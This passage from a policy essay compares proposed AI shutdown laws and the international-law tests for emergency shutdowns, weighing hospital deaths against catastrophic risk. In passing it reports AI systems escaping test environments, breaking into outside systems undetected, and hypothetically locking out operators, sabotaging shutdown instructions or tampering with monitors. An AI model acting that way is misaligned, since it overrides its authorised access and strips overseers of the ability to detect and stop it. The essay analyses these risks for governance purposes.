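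That rule limits harm, but it is ambiguous. On one reading, it compares the order only with the incident itself, so 200 deaths are plainly out of proportion if a system has concealed a file and hurt nobody. A defender of the shutdown could answer that the "nature" of an incident includes what it might lead to, and that this one might lead to human extinction. On that reading, proportionality would again depend on an expected-value calculation. A court would have to choose between the readings, and the bill gives it little guidance.

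The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by AI agents as the reason for urgency, yet several of the best-known cases of 2026 began as tests. His office says that in the Hugging Face breach, models escaped from a sealed test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that a test ends once the system is inside another company's computers. But "other structured testing" has no such definition, and a company that wanted to resist an order would point to it.

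### Whom an order would reach

The US House of Representatives bill lists four actions: stopping the model from running, cutting off its users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. None of these goes beyond the model on the ladder of shutdown options. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might try to order more, but only from a company that the bill covers. The bill would not cover a firm that rents out buildings and machines but sells no AI of its own.

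In the invented case, no narrower measure will work in time. Ordering the developer to try again would achieve nothing, and the bill gives no clear power to cut off the whole region. The bill therefore largely leaves the choice between 200 patients and a possible catastrophe unaddressed.

Once an order is issued, the company must preserve the model and its records, and must notify users "to the extent practicable" about how the order might affect them. Hospitals would hear about a shutdown as it happened, too late to print medication lists. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a three-day shutdown would be over by then. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill doesn't give hospitals or patients that right, and it sets no expiration date for orders. Disobeying an order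 could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

Press material from Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the bill as setting up a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown, in which the government's tools match the severity of the incident. The bill's text is weaker. When the Secretary writes the detailed rules, she must *consider* requiring companies to be able to respond in stages wherever there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. The stages include slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. She must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. These are sensible things to think about in advance, and moving to a backup could save lives in a hospital that uses the AI system directly. But none of them is a condition of an emergency order, so the Secretary could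 comply by considering them and writing nothing down.

### The proposal that Britain rejected

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down AI systems or entire data centres.

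To use the power, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of computer systems, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

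"Reasonable grounds" is an evidence requirement, and it is easier to meet than the American requirement of a finding that something has occurred. "Reasonable likelihood" works as a probability floor, although nobody has given it a number. Few people would call one in 1,000, the worked example's value of *c*, a reasonable likelihood, but ten per cent might qualify. The vague floor avoids the absurd jumps at an exact threshold, but the minister would have to guess, probably in a hurry, where a court would put it.

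The amendment does not limit the harm a shutdown may cause. It does not require the minister to try a narrower measure first or to weigh the hospital deaths, though human rights law and the courts' ordinary power to review ministers' decisions would still apply. The omission is awkward because switching off a cloud region would itself disrupt essential services on a large scale, which is one of the catastrophes the power exists to prevent. A minister could meet every condition in the text and still close a data centre to prevent a disruption no worse than the one the closure causes.

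Sobel relies more on scrutiny afterwards. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If she used the enforcement powers in the regulations, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. Data centres would need secure lines to the government and regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would also have to report on the incident and put measures in place to prevent another. That last rule makes sense for the machines running the suspect system, but if it applied to a shared building, it could stretch the three-day shutdown in the invented case to weeks and keep hospital records offline long after the danger had passed.

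The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, as recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but did not add it to the bill. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

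On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's Press Association report, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's account of the government's reasoning that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes the danger very seriously, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect anyone from superintelligent systems built in America.

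This argument is about *s*, the chance that the shutdown works where a milder step would not. It doesn't depend on whether catastrophe is likely, so Kokotajlo and a sceptic can both accept it. It gives good reason to doubt that Britain could protect itself by blocking access to foreign models. It is less convincing when the suspect system runs on machines in Britain, because cutting the power might stop the only copy. The Cabinet Office's reply doesn't deal with that case.

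Since then the government has concentrated on finding out what happens in AI incidents. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that officials were drawing up plans for AI agents that cause serious harm (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He was also considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on understanding AI security incidents, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

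Elle Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause is broader than that description suggests. She writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She complains that Parliament would have only about a day to examine it. The bill was still in its closing stages in late October.

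Near-miss reports would help officials estimate *c*, though they can't stop a rogue system. Nobody can estimate *c* from incidents that companies keep to themselves.

### Asking a court first

Anthropic has proposed putting the burden of proof on the government. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

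The proposal concerns blocking a model, which is narrower than closing a data centre, but the same test could govern either. It combines an evidence requirement with something like a probability floor, because a merely conceivable risk is not imminent. It also moves the decision from the official who received the alarm to a judge, who has no reason to fear blame for a catastrophe she failed to prevent and would ask how many other alarms the same program had raised.

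A court test need not take weeks, because American courts can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side. But a judge who hears only from the government, at night, about a system that few people understand, may be little better placed to decide than the official. The company that owns the model has lawyers and a commercial reason to resist, but the hospitals would probably not have a lawyer at the hearing or even know it was taking place.

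### Acting inside another country

A government that wants to shut down an AI system abroad can ask the host country to do it. If the host agrees, the shutdown raises no question of international law between them. If the host refuses, and the foreign government cuts cables or breaks into the data centre's controls, it will probably have violated the host's sovereignty. It might then plead necessity.

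The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the conditions for a plea of necessity in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other country or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the situation can't use the plea.

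The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997 in a case about two dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build them, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing damage to wildlife and to Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest but rejected Hungary's plea.

The court held that serious uncertainty about what the dams might do could not by itself establish a peril, and that fear of a possible peril was not enough. "Imminent" meant much more than "possible". A danger far in the future could be imminent, but only if it was already clear that it was certain and inevitable. Hungary also had other options, such as treating the river water and adding gravel to the riverbed, and their higher cost did not excuse it from using them.

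Necessity therefore requires strong evidence and a high minimum probability. In the worked example, the chance that the system is out of control and will cause a catastrophe is one in 100,000, which is the kind of possibility the court dismissed. If engineers have watched the system lock out its operators, the chance is 5 per cent. No court has decided a case of this kind, and whether 5 per cent is enough depends on what counts as the peril. If the peril is the catastrophe, it is unlikely and the plea probably fails. If the peril is a one in 20 risk that everyone dies, that risk exists now, and the engineers' records may establish it. The court observed that the word "peril" suggests risk, and the Commission's commentary allows for some uncertainty about the future so long as the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

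The Commission's own examples are easier cases than an AI shutdown. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After salvage attempts failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Nobody objected, since the danger was visible from the coast, milder steps had failed, and the ship was empty of people. None of these conditions holds for a suspect AI system in a building full of hospital records.

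| Part of the calculation | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment | Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm true? | Incident must have occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe it | Evidence must establish the peril |
| Will a catastrophe follow? | No requirement | Reasonable likelihood | Grave and imminent |
| Would a milder step work? | Only through proportionality | No requirement | Must be the only way |
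| Harm to bystanders | Only through proportionality | No requirement | No serious harm to the other country's essential interests |

Article 25 covers every part of the calculation but, unlike the formula, it doesn't let strength on one part make up for weakness on another. A state that has shown only a remote possibility of harm can't strengthen its case by adding that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, which makes the rule hard to exploit with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. It could also forbid a shutdown that nearly everyone would want, if 200 hospital deaths counted as serious harm to the host's essential interests and the alternative were a real chance of extinction. A defender would answer that the host also has an essential interest in surviving, so the shutdown protects more than it impairs.

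The rule about contributing to the situation might also prevent a country from pleading necessity if its own company built the rogue system after its regulators had ignored warnings. The commentary requires the contribution to be substantial, so merely being home to the developer is probably not enough to rule out the plea.

### Bombing a data centre

Necessity can't justify a war of aggression, because the Commission's articles exclude acts that breach the most basic rules of international law. A state that wanted to bomb a data centre would need authorisation from the UN Security Council or a claim of self-defence. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has attacked when a private company's software escapes control.

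If the countries are already at war, the law of armed conflict applies as well. Its practical relevance was clear in March 2026, when drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf disrupted banks and payment services. A commercial data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Renting part of the building to an army might be enough. The attacker must still consider everyone else who uses the data centre.

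The rule of proportionality in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Of all the tests, it most resembles the shutdown formula, because it compares two forecasts. However, it doesn't specify how many deaths a given advantage is worth, and "excessive" does not mean "greater".

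The rule does limit which advantages a commander may count. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, the advantage should be substantial and fairly close, and commanders should disregard one that is hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. A five in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe is hardly perceptible, so it would not count, just as it would not under a probability floor. Averting the catastrophe also may not be a military advantage unless the enemy is using the AI system to fight.

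The hospital deaths, by contrast, probably would count, although they happen miles from the explosion. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* lets commanders ignore remote harms, but if an attack on a power station cuts off a hospital and patients are likely to die soon afterwards for lack of power, those deaths count. Deaths for lack of patient records seem no different. The rule therefore counts deaths that are likely and soon but ignores a benefit that is improbable and far off, as a Pascalian objector would want.

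### Whether waiting for an incident is too late

All of these tests make officials wait for something before acting. The obvious objection is that an AI system might give no usable warning. The first provable incident might come minutes before the catastrophe, or the system might behave perfectly until it is too strong to stop. A law that requires proof would then protect people from less dangerous AI systems but not from the most dangerous one.

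The law can, however, choose which kind of incident to wait for before a shutdown. Under the American bill, concealment, sabotage of a shutdown instruction or tampering with a monitoring system is enough, even if nobody has died. One would expect a dangerous system to do these things before it did anything worse. Waiting for evidence that a system has disabled its monitors is much more reasonable than waiting for ten deaths, which would be reckless.

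That reply works only if somebody is monitoring for incidents. A system that hides its actions well can commit a covered incident without anyone knowing. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models broke into an outside organisation's systems, and the company didn't notice for seven months. Anyone who relies on early triggers has to spend money on detecting them.

By the defence's own arithmetic, even a short wait can lose more lives than it saves. In the worked example, waiting for proof would spare about 196 patients on average, much as waiting for a second test would. But each 1 per cent reduction in the shutdown's chance of working would mean 40 more expected deaths, so the formula would favour acting on suspicion if the delay reduced that chance by more than about 5 per cent. Anyone who trusts the figure of 4,000 lives saved should therefore dislike every law described here, though they would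 have much less reason to if they thought it was a guess, because the figure of 196 patients is better supported.

Suspicion can justify some measures but not others, which narrows the dispute. Slowing a system down, cutting its outside connections or suspending a few accounts will rarely kill anyone, so officials could do these things on weak evidence and apologise later if they were wrong. The American bill's staged response to a "credible risk" is a step towards this approach. A law could go further and require stronger evidence for orders with greater expected harm. It could require a finding for an order that might kill patients, but not for one that would only inconvenience customers. Officials would then seldom have to choose between a drastic step and doing nothing.

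In the invented case, the milder steps have failed and the evidence is still thin, so legislators have to choose which error to risk. Requiring proof means accepting a small, unknown chance of disaster to avoid many needless deaths. Legislators who think that chance is not small should say so and lower the standard of proof. Leaving the standard high and hoping that officials will break the law in a real emergency would be worse, because the officials most willing to break it may be the most easily frightened.

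### Reducing the number of deaths

Governments can also make the choice less terrible by preparing for it. A commentator named Kairinos is right that a switch should not be the main safety measure, though he went too far when he told TechRound that anyone who has to switch off an AI system completely has already overlooked the warning signs. A system might fail suddenly. Preparing the hospitals would help too, because if they can manage for three days without the cloud, a mistaken shutdown would be tolerable.

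The cheapest preparation is to give each hospital its own fallback. A computer on every ward could keep a recent copy of medication lists, allergies and test results, which staff could read without a network connection. Staff would need to practise using it, but Sobel's amendment would require emergency exercises only at data centres. Those exercises could test whether a data centre switches off safely without testing how the wards cope, which is the harder part of the problem.

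Hospitals can also keep a second copy of their systems in another region. This works well against an ordinary fault, but a rogue AI system might have copied itself to the second region too. If both regions use the same login service, shutting down the first could also lock staff out of the second. A backup with a different provider, or on the hospital's own premises, costs more but is more reliable.

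Here is how preparation would change the invented case, if an unprepared hospital loses one patient on average and a well-prepared one loses 0.1.

| Preparation among the 200 hospitals | Expected deaths | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| Half have good fallback systems | 110 | 1 in 73 million |
| All have good fallback systems | 20 | 1 in 400 million |
| All have them, and nine in ten are also hosted away from the AI system | 2 | 1 in 4 billion |

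In the second row, the unprepared half accounts for 100 of the 110 deaths. Extra money for a hospital that already copes well would save almost nobody, so governments should start with the worst-prepared hospitals, especially in rural areas where the next hospital is far away.

Separate hosting reduces the number of hospitals that a shutdown order would disrupt. A government could forbid companies to run the most powerful AI systems in the same buildings as hospital records, or on the same power supply. The separation would also have to include the software that manages the machines. Cloud providers would charge more, because they save money by having customers share facilities. But the authorities could then shut down an AI building with little more hesitation than they would have about closing a factory.

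British MPs have discussed the related problem of many organisations depending on the same few suppliers. During the debate in June, a Liberal Democrat MP said that about 55 per cent of central government organisations had more than 60 per cent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers. One amendment recorded in Hansard would have capped how many customers in a single sector could have their IT managed by the same firm, so that the firm's failure could not seriously disrupt the country. The amendment was not aimed at AI and did not cover firms that own data centres. Extending the same cap to cloud regions would stop all of a city's hospitals from going offline together, so ambulances would have somewhere to go. Another proposal would have made the government publish a strategy for depending less on foreign suppliers. The Commons rejected it by 255 votes to 77, according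 to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Narrower switches also help. The American bill would require AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their own models, and chip-level controls could isolate a few machines in a shared building. If such a switch is likely to work, the authorities will seldom need to close the region, which lowers *s* for the regional shutdown in the formula. Engineers would have to test the switches regularly and keep them out of reach of the systems they control.

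Lower deaths per shutdown could tempt officials to order more shutdowns. If preparation cut deaths per shutdown from 200 to 20 and officials then ordered ten times as many, just as many patients would die. The evidence requirement should therefore stay in place after hospitals improve. The case for these improvements, unlike the case for a shutdown, doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk from AI. A hospital that can work without the cloud for three days is also ready for ransomware, a faulty update or a flood at the data centre, all of which have happened before.
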